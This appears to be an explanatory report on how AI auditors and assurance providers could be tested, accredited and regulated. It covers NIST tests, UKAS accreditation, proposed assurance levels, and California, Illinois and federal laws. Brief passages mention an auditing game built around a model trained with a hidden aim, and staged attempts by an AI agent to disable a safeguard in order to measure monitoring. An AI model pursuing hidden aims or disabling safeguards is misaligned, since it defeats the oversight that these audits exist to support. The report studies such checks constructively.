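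A proficiency test for auditors would need more models per team than most of these games have used. Suppose a good auditor finds 90% of planted flaws and a mediocre one finds 60%. If each examines ten flawed models and must find the flaw in at least eight, the good auditor passes 93% of the time and the mediocre one 17%. With four models and a pass mark of four, the good auditor would fail about a third of the time. The test would also need ten models without planted flaws to measure false alarms. At three days per model, it would take each team 60 working days, so organisers would probably have to use simpler flaws or shorter investigations.

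### Second teams

When nobody knows the true answer, a second team can repeat the audit, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If the two teams disagree about something checkable, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both teams may have missed the same thing.

The overlap between two teams' lists of faults can give a rough idea of how many remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 10 are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at around 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both used the same tools and noticed the same obvious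 faults, the overlap would be too large and the estimate of what they missed too low.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore tried out testers on AI products that were in use or close to it. The AI Verify Foundation, a government-founded nonprofit, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

The testers first had to work out which failures mattered for each product, and they found that suitable test data rarely existed. They often had to examine the steps inside an application because they could not tell from its final answer where an error had come from. Many used an AI model to grade the answers. The foundation recommended doing this only with care and human checks.

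The pilot gave a realistic picture of the work, but it did not measure how well the testers did it. The organisers had not planted any faults in the products, and generally only one firm tested each product. A firm that missed a serious problem would have looked the same as a firm whose client had none. Planting a few faults, or having a second firm test some of the products, would have helped to tell the two apart.

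### What can go wrong with a standing test

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. In Anthropic's game, auditors could search the training data for documents that the organisers had written to create the hidden aim. An accidental flaw might have no such documents to find. Organisers can plant subtler flaws, but only of kinds they have thought of.

Vendors also adapt their products to a test they take repeatedly. Grother and colleagues give this as one reason NIST accepts only one face recognition program from each developer every four months. Even if NIST keeps its test photographs secret, a developer that sees its score after every entry can keep the changes that raise it. Over many entries, the program may improve more on NIST's photographs than on other photographs.

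Secret test material can leak or go out of date. For the AI-text pilot, NIST took its news articles from a collection it had already shared with researchers for earlier summarisation contests. If the human summaries came from there too, a team that had the collection could have recognised some of them. Students' writing style also changes, and the AI half of the test needs new samples whenever a major model is released. The pilot used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which few people would use to write an essay in 2026.

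These tests also need funding. NIST accepts entries from any country to its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a face recognition test, and doesn't charge developers. It therefore doesn't rely on fees, but it does rely on a government budget. During a lapse in federal funding, NIST posted a notice on its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) page that it would not respond to submissions. The tests had also stopped in August 2025 for a computer upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

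Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reported that since October 2026, new entrants to NIST's test of searching a large database have first had to reach a minimum accuracy at comparing two faces. This presumably saves computing time, but it also keeps the weakest new products out of the database results, where buyers might have wanted to see how poorly they perform.

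### Which claims a test can settle

| Claim | What a standing test could establish |
|---|---|
| "Our detector wrongly flags under 1% of student essays" | Whether this is true of one version and of writers like those in the test |
| "Our accuracy is among the highest on the market" | Whether this is true among the products that entered |
| "Our software has no bias" | That the claim is false, or that any difference is below a stated size |
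| "Our auditors find hidden flaws" | How often they find the kinds of flaw that organisers can plant |
| "This student used AI" | Only how often the detector is wrong about other people's texts |
| "The risk of catastrophe from this model is low" | Very little directly |

A test can disprove the claim about bias but never fully confirm it, because a larger sample might reveal a smaller difference, or one in a group that nobody had examined. A vendor could still make a useful, testable claim, such as that no group's false positive rate is more than twice another's.

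An organiser cannot score the claim about catastrophe directly, but could test parts of the argument behind it. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to disable a safeguard. A tester could stage a hundred such attempts and count how many the monitoring caught. If it caught 95, readers would have a measured detection rate for that kind of attempt, but they would still have to judge whether a more capable model would try something the tester had not thought of.

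## What would accreditation add, and who proposes it?

A hospital cannot test every laboratory that offers to check its software. With accreditation, it can find out whether a recognised body has already examined the laboratory. In November 2026 the head of Schellman, an American assessment firm, asked who audits the AI auditors and said she saw a large loophole in a White House AI deal (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if more customers insisted on it.

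### The chain of trust

A British company that makes software for screening job applications might hire a certifier to show customers that it manages AI responsibly. The certifier audits the company against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. The customers may know nothing about the certifier, so UKAS, the national accreditation service, examines it. Accreditation bodies from other countries in turn examine UKAS.

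| Under examination | Examiner | Main standards | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | A certifier | ISO/IEC 42001 | It has a working system for managing its AI |
| The certifier | UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | It is competent and impartial enough to issue these certificates |
| UKAS | Its foreign counterparts | ISO/IEC 17011 | It assesses certifiers properly |

UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains the standards in the first two rows. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, so long experience of auditing factories is not enough to qualify a firm.

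UKAS reads certifiers' paperwork and also watches them work, as it did in Britain, America, China and India during its 2025 pilot. An observer can see whether an auditor asks sensible questions and follows up weak answers. But unlike in a proficiency test, nobody plants faults for the auditor to find, so if the auditor and the observer both miss a problem, neither will know.

The pilot's first group had seven certifiers, including Schellman, and twelve more were applying. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, was the first to be accredited, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in November 2025. BSI already had Dutch accreditation by then, and BSI (2026) announced American accreditation the following March.

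### What the certificate says about the product

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company follows a process for managing AI, not that its model has passed a test.

The recruitment company might have a rule that staff test the software for sex bias every quarter, a manager who must read the results, and a record of what she decided. An auditor can confirm all of this without running any CVs through the software. The standard sets no maximum for bias, so two certified companies could sell products with very different error rates.

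The certificate is still some evidence about the product, because a company that never looks for faults will rarely fix them. Workado had never tested its detector and would have struggled to justify this to a competent auditor.

Buyers could easily read too much into a certificate, since even accreditation and certification bodies describe it loosely. When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it said that ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations ensure that "systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles of good practice". No management standard can ensure that a system is safe. In August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB to certify individuals who implement ISO/IEC 42001 or audit companies against it, and PECB (2026) mistakenly described them as "implementing and auditing AI systems". Someone with this qualification knows how to audit a management system, but may never have tested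 a model.

A customer worried about bias needs a different service. BSI sells one that examines algorithms, models and datasets. According to DSIT, this service uses another standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias consistently. UKAS's accreditation of BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover that work.

### Britain starts with people

DSIT's roadmap of September 2025 says that the quality of the AI assurance on sale in Britain is unclear. Certificates of competence already existed, but they were hard to judge, and UKAS had not accredited any of the organisations that issued them. DSIT considered three options: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for.

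Under process certification, a firm would get a quality mark for one method, such as its bias audit. DSIT saw several problems with this. Firms combine methods differently for each customer, a certified method is hard to update, and a quality mark may lead people to think experts agree on best practice when they don't. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the cost.

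Accrediting firms is difficult for different reasons, because assurance providers do such varied work that general requirements would be hard to write, and few standards exist for an accreditor to apply. DSIT thought the most feasible step was accredited certification of firms' management systems, but anyone judging the quality of a firm's tests would again have to infer it from the firm's procedures.

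The remaining option was to register or certify individuals. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and DSIT expected a recognised qualification to reassure customers and attract recruits. Research done with the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that assurance firms mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. But DSIT thought it was too early for a regulated profession. It first wanted a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, with certification to follow, perhaps beginning with auditors.

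The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 practitioners and other experts. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge and an understanding of law and risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should accredit or certify them. The two organisations recommend separate tracks for different kinds of audit, since someone who audits a bank's software needs different knowledge from someone who audits a social network.

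Starting with individuals makes sense if the main problem is a lack of skill. That evidently wasn't the main problem in Gujarat, since the same audit firms were more honest under the experiment's rules. A qualification would have shown the factories' customers that an auditor knew how to measure smoke, but they had reason to doubt auditors' honesty rather than their skill.

### What Britain has delivered

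The profession has developed more slowly than the institutions around it. DSIT's consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, with a mandate to produce the ethics code and skills framework in its first year, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Both were still under way in late September. techUK's *One year on* (2026) noted that the sector had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

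BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's founding members, which include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, with BCS as chair. Some of them have a commercial interest in the outcome. BSI sells certificates, and BCS is a membership body that could plausibly run the register it has called for. It would be odd to leave these organisations out, because they know more about qualifications than almost anyone else, but the consortium could end up favouring the schemes its members already offer.

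In the roadmap, the government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications from spring 2026. In January it announced a Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL called a cornerstone of the fund. Greenberg puts the government's contribution to the centre at £10.5 million in *UK Launches New Centre for AI Measurement*. If that money came out of the fund, only £0.5 million was left for anyone else. At the end of September techUK was still inviting people to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

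The centre may matter more to accreditation than the fund does. Its work includes defining what a test of an AI system measures and how uncertain the result is, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, an event held on 10 November. An accreditor needs those definitions before it can say whether a laboratory has measured something well.

### Levels of assurance for frontier AI

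British accreditation so far gives customers information about the certifier. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would indicate how much readers can rely on a particular audit. The levels don't grade the company, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a model was dangerous.

| Level | Length | Access, each level adding to the one before | Confidence in the conclusion |
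|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, training and testing logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Rests mainly on evidence the auditor checked directly |
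| 3, high | Years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very likely to be right |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

A level-one auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss abilities that take skill to draw out of a model, or a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. At level two, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for cherry-picked results, but could still miss a secret training run.

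METR's recent work does not fit neatly into these levels. Its October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment used only the internal version of the company's report, which is less access than level one normally involves. Its later assessment from inside Anthropic's offices had access closer to level two, but took weeks rather than months. A label would have helped readers see how different the two reviews were.

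Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level-one audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and a level-two audit $1 million or more. Levels three and four could cost several million dollars a year. From level three upward, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

Level two is the first to call for accredited evaluators. Nobody accredits evaluators of frontier AI yet, so Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with a basic certificate and endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation could qualify through its certified staff and its quality management. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let academics take part.

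They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from a firm that did poor work. Repeating audits would test competence much more directly than checking qualifications, though developers would have to give access to two teams instead of one.

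In a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed something closer to a single national tester, an American standards body for AI resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. If the industry ran and funded the body, someone outside the industry would still have to check its tests.

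### AIUC-1 and insurance

The AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that helps fund AVERI, has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. A business that sells an agent has it assessed against the standard and can then buy insurance for losses the agent causes. The assessment can accompany a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so the pairing makes AI assurance part of a purchasing process they already know.

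Insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to care whether the assessment is right. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year for a policy that pays $5 million if a certified agent fails badly. Before expenses, the insurer breaks even if one agent in a hundred fails each year. If careless assessors let the rate rise to two in a hundred, it loses an average of $50,000 a year per policy. By contrast, a rating agency in Bolton and colleagues' model loses only future business when it inflates a rating, and only if someone notices.

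The incentive covers only losses that turn into claims. A job applicant whom a biased agent rejects will probably never know about the bias, so the insurer will never pay her. A policy with a $5 million limit also gives the insurer no more reason to worry about a $5 billion disaster than about a $5 million one. An insurer that owns the standard also wants customers, and could attract them by making certification easier. It would have to pay the resulting claims, but perhaps not for several years.

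### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign them auditors. Participating companies would no longer choose or directly pay their auditors.

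This resembles the Gujarat experiment, but a clearinghouse that only assigned and paid auditors, without re-checking their work or rewarding accuracy, might achieve less. The law also required Gujarat's factories to be audited. If joining is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad report may stay out unless customers or governments start to treat that as a warning.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, prefer supervised private auditors to direct testing by an agency, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it too could come under political pressure, although a president who pressured it would still have to get a private auditor to produce a false result.

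Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a comparable central fund, independently managed, that would set its own entry rules. Assessors would need a record of red teaming and strong security, and would use approved methods that could change with the technology.

| Scheme | What earns the recognition | Who grants it | On what evidence | Who pays |
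|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS accreditation | A certifier | UKAS | Its procedures, its staff and audits that UKAS has watched | The certifier, out of its clients' fees |
| British profession | An individual | Undecided | Skills and adherence to a code | Undecided |
| AI Assurance Levels | A single audit | The auditor, who states the level in the report | The access and methods used | From level three, not the company under audit |
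| AIUC-1 | A company's AI agent | An assessor working to the insurer's standard | Controls and tests | The company |
| Clearinghouse | An auditing firm | A federal body | Minimum benchmarks and standards | AI companies, through a common fund |

The schemes could work together. For example, a clearinghouse could assign an accredited firm with certified staff to carry out a level-two audit. But none of the schemes can replace reviewing the audit itself.

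### Is it too early?

An accreditor cannot judge whether an auditor measures something correctly if nobody agrees on how to measure it. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, made this argument in August when it opposed SB 813, the bill under which California will designate AI auditors. It pointed out in its letter that the state had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit, or what an audit should examine. Official recognition might therefore favour particular methods before anyone knew which worked.

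The group's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which might prefer fewer audits, and the accounting firm EY, which might prefer more. Its argument is strong against a general title such as "AI auditor" but much weaker against a narrow one. Accreditors already recognise laboratories for particular tests under another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and could do the same for AI. A laboratory could show that it measures false matches in face recognition well, because NIST has spent years working out how to measure them. It could not yet show that it measures catastrophic risk well, because METR and Anthropic disagree on what evidence would be adequate.

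The Business Software Alliance would rather California relied on international accreditation, and notes that the international committee on AI has already published more than 20 standards. But current AI accreditation mostly concerns management systems, so a hospital couldn't use it to find out how many tumours a program misses. The Alliance also recommends impact assessments and risk management programmes, which companies carry out themselves. These may well reduce harm, but they don't help a customer who doubts what the company says.

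Early standards can also hinder good work. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees felt that standards in practice limited what assessors could examine and find. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals of an audit and leaving the methods free to change. This would suit a field where tests go out of date within months, but accreditors would have to use more judgement and might reach different conclusions about the same firm.

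### Would it favour large firms?

The cost of accreditation falls hardest on small firms. If accreditation costs £40,000 a year, a firm that does 200 audits a year pays £200 per audit, while one that does ten pays £4,000. Requiring assessors to have a track record, as the Tech Policy Press proposal does, is even harder on newcomers. The first seven certifiers in UKAS's pilot were established businesses such as BSI, Intertek and LRQA.

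The specialists who know most about AI often work in small organisations, so a scheme that excluded those organisations could make audits worse. Brundage and colleagues would let large firms lead and bring in specialists as subcontractors. The Federation of American Scientists wants its common fund to support new entrants. A certificate for individuals might help too, because a firm of five people can employ someone who has one.

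The lack of accreditation also favours large firms. Buyers who can't judge quality will often choose a well-known firm, and a good small firm has no cheap way to prove that its work is good. Accreditation would give it one, provided the fee was low enough and the assessment distinguished good work from bad.

### When the check is weak

The value of accreditation depends almost entirely on how well it separates good providers from poor ones. In the earlier example, half the audits were worth 100 and half were worth 20, so buyers would pay only the average, 60. The good providers left because their costs were 70.

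Suppose an accreditor tests whether every provider can find planted flaws, and 93% of the good providers and 17% of the poor ones pass. About 85% of accredited providers are good. An audit from an accredited provider is worth about 88 on average, so buyers will pay more than 70 and the good providers can stay.

Suppose instead that the accreditor only reads providers' procedures, and passes 95% of the good providers and 90% of the poor ones. Just over half of the accredited providers are then good, and an audit from an accredited provider is worth about 61. Buyers who understand this will pay barely more than before. Buyers who mistake the paperwork check for the harder test will pay up to 88 for audits worth 61, and much of the overpayment will go to poor providers.

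The danger is real in AI because many available tests are poor. DSIT cites World Privacy Forum research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The Business Software Alliance warned that California could lend credibility to firms with widely varying expertise, since the bill required neither experience nor validated methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

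These are better reasons to make accreditation demanding than to do without it, because customers already rely on auditors whom nobody has checked. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* welcomed the British roadmap's attention to providers' independence, competence and ethics. A demanding accreditor would also require providers to have a record of finding real faults.

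### What it would have changed for AI detectors

ISO/IEC 42001 did not exist when Turnitin launched its detector in April 2023, but a certificate would have changed little even if it had. A vendor can have good procedures for training its model, handling complaints and releasing updates, and still advertise an error rate that is wrong for a particular school's students.

An accredited testing laboratory would have been more useful if it had used a good method. Testing the detectors on essays by both native and non-native English speakers would have exposed the high error rates that Liang and colleagues found, and could have done so before schools bought the software. If the laboratory had used only native speakers' essays, it would have passed the same detectors, and universities would have had an official-looking report to show students who complained.

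The laboratory would also have needed rules on matters that vendors and researchers still treat differently, such as whether a "mixed" verdict counts as a flag and how long a text must be. Vendors change their detectors so often that a six-month certification process for each version would have been useless. Accrediting the laboratory makes more sense, because it can then test every new version within days.

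Someone would still have had to ask for the report. Workado's subscribers didn't know they might need one, and Cal State apparently bought Turnitin's detector without any such check. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. Cal State, with 22 campuses on one contract, could have done the same by refusing to buy the detector without an accredited test of the current version. Turnitin would have had a strong reason to comply, and smaller colleges could have read the result for free.

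## What do the new laws ask of AI auditors?

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws about AI audits. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California will register AI auditors and give some of them an official title, but neither of its two laws requires anyone to hire one. A bill in Congress would go further than either state's laws. The European Union requires outside assessment for some AI products and lets the makers of many others assess their own.

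### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO). IVO status is for auditors with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply.

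Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have people with enough technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are free of control by the companies they assess. It does not have to test whether they can find faults, but it writes the application requirements, so it could ask them to examine models with planted flaws. Without such a test, poor auditors could gain designation almost as easily as good ones.

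The company under assessment may pay the IVO at "reasonable market rates", but the IVO may not accept a fee that depends on the result. This would probably rule out the payment terms that credit-rating agencies once used. An IVO may still have an incentive to please its client, because a satisfied client is more likely to hire it again.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance. These reports start no sooner than 12 months after the IVO's designation. The law does not require an IVO to send the state its findings about a particular AI system. The agency will write procedures for suspending IVOs over misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. However, the law does not provide for anyone to repeat an IVO's work, so the agency may learn of a careless audit only if somebody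 complains.

A developer can still be sued after a clean audit. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can tell the court about the audit, and the court decides how much it matters.

### What the legislature took out of SB 813

The bill originally gave certified developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the summary of each version, shows that California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

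Such a presumption could be worth millions of dollars a year to a developer. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year of losing a $200 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $20 million. A certificate that reduced that chance by a quarter would be worth $5 million a year, which would give the developer a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The certifier would be selling legal protection as well as information. Under the signed law, a certificate is worth less to a developer in court, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

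The legislature replaced this plan with a state commission on AI standards and safety, and then dropped the commission too. The July analysis *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) said the commission would have seven members, who would write minimum and advanced standards. The minimum standards would have shown whether an AI system met the requirements of state law, and the advanced standards whether it did substantially better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI.

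The objection to the commission was fair, but somebody still has to set criteria. Under the final law, the agency convenes working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria for IVOs. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will help to decide who is fit to audit them. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks, and without a common minimum standard, a developer could more easily look for the IVO whose benchmarks suit it best.

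The changes probably made the bill easier to pass. The state senate approved an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and the final one by 37 to 0.

### California's AB 1405

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. It requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, and auditors must show their registration number in their advertising.

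An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. For example, California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a developer did so would be covered. A test that measures how many tumours a program misses probably would not be covered, and a laboratory could go on selling it without registering. It is less clear whether the work of a team that attacks a developer's monitoring systems, as METR's staff have done, would be covered, because the developer may have promised that monitoring in its framework. Vendors of AI detectors do not need to register, since they check texts rather than AI systems.

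Both laws define an AI auditor as someone who works "on behalf of a third party". That third party is evidently the client, whereas ISO/IEC uses "third party" to mean the assessor.

Registration is easy to get. According to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, a short description of its services, any accreditations it holds and its standard procedure. There is no exam or minimum experience requirement. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but some customers will surely assume it is.

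On the form, auditors must explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, and the agency will publish the explanation, minus trade secrets. This could be very useful. Schools that bought AI detectors had no such document to consult. An auditor that advertised a 95% success rate at finding bias would have to explain publicly where the figure came from, and other auditors could point out any flaws.

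The law also sets rules for independence:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee does not count as such an interest.
- It may not audit systems or controls that it designed, built or ran for the client.
- It may not assign someone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.
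- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client until they have finished.

The legislature weakened the last of these rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an engineer can join the company right after finishing the audit, as long as nobody discussed the job until then. But an engineer who wants the job may be able to signal interest without discussing it, by giving the company a favorable audit.

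The auditor must describe the audit's scope, results and limits, including anything it could not examine and any important gaps in its access. It must also suggest fixes for any faults it finds, where appropriate. This is close to what readers of METR's reviews needed to know. But the auditor is only required to give the report to the client, who does not have to show it to anyone. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help an investigator who already had a reason to look.

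An auditor's employees may report its violations to the attorney general, the labour commissioner or the agency, and the auditor may not punish them for it. In Gujarat, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements, and their own staff would have known first. The protection covers only reports of the auditor's breaches of AB 1405, so it does not extend to an employee who wants to reveal that the client's model is dangerous.

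If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Removal would end its business in covered audits. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general, but AB 1405 sets no fines of its own.

### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but they count as meeting the law's rules on independence, competence and the contents of reports if they follow their own profession's rules. Their reports must still cover the subjects the law requires. If the agency finds that an accountant has violated the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

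The exemption saves accountants from following two overlapping sets of rules, and their profession has far more experience enforcing auditors' independence than any AI organization does. Much of a covered audit also resembles work accountants already do, such as checking whether a company followed its own procedures. The exemption's weakness is that accountants and their regulators may lack technical expertise in AI. If an accounting firm with few AI specialists misjudged a model's safeguards, the board that regulates accountants would have to decide whether the firm had been careless, and the board's investigators may know no more about AI than the firm did.

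### Auditors first, audits later

The two California laws regulate a service that the state may not yet require anyone to buy. When the Assembly committee reviewed the subject in July 2026, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in California, although legislators had tried several times. An earlier version of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, and an earlier version of its 2025 law on companion chatbots (programs people talk to for company) would have required regular audits. Both bills became law without the audit requirements. Two more chatbot bills with annual audits were still before the legislature that July.

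The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. The groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have professional standards and face consequences for misconduct before the state relied on them. This argument was largely true, though businesses that dislike audits have an obvious reason to make it. AB 1405 and SB 813 address the problem by organising the auditors first. But a firm must now spend money on becoming an IVO without knowing how many customers will want one.

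On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also told them to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The agency can open the registry early, but the ban on unregistered auditors will still start in January 2029 because the legislature wrote that date into the law.

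In November the governor's office recommended much larger changes to the system. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. These changes would bring back the state standards that SB 813 had lost and add a duty to be audited, which SB 813 never included.

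These are still only recommendations. In late November, Newsom said he was "ready to go" on new laws but needed legislative leaders to join him, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He had less than six weeks left in office. On 2 December, Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) reported that he was planning another order to let agencies prepare for such laws before they pass.

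### Illinois requires an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The act applies to companies that develop large AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it, and update it every year. They must also hire an outside auditor each year to check that they have complied with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

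The California committee's analysis sets out the terms of the audit. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, which is more access than most outside evaluators have had. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important departures, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people involved, describe the methods and evidence, disclose conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

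Illinois regulates how audits are done more than who may do them. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the terms the committee lists include no licence, registry or official list of qualified firms. Accountants have agreed standards for checking a company's controls, but there are none for judging whether a frontier model is safe. Two competent auditors could therefore do quite different work and both claim to have followed best practice.

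The developer also writes the framework that the auditor checks. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and its records show that it has always done so. The auditor can report substantial compliance even if the test was too easy to reveal the danger. A good auditor might criticise the test when assessing internal controls, but the law does not clearly require this. METR went further in its reviews of Anthropic by asking whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion about risk.

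The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report. The developer publishes a high-level summary for the public. None of the audit terms the committee lists would stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad report, but the attorney general would have a signed account of what the developer had done wrong.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on outside assessment but does not define who qualifies as an assessor, which is apparently the loophole Desai had in mind. A developer could hire a team with months of access to its models, or a consultant who reads a few documents, and call either one's work an independent assessment.

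In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a more detailed system in a draft called the Great American AI Act. A federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the act and whether its safety framework was adequate, so a developer could not pass just by following a weak framework.

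The centre would receive the results, refer cases to the US attorney general and periodically publish combined findings. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, supported the draft and called the assessment "an independent crash test of the products themselves". It explained the federal centre, not the company, would decide how much risk was acceptable. If an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

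By 22 July the two had a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which also uses IVOs. *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training. A fixed number is easy to apply but may miss capable models as training methods improve. If a model takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train this year and an equally capable one takes half as many next year, the second model will fall below the threshold.

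*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) still described the act as a proposal in late November, with OpenAI among its supporters. If the act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, whether an AI system needs an outside assessor depends on the product. Software that reads chest scans, for example, is normally a medical device under European law, and its maker usually needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that check.

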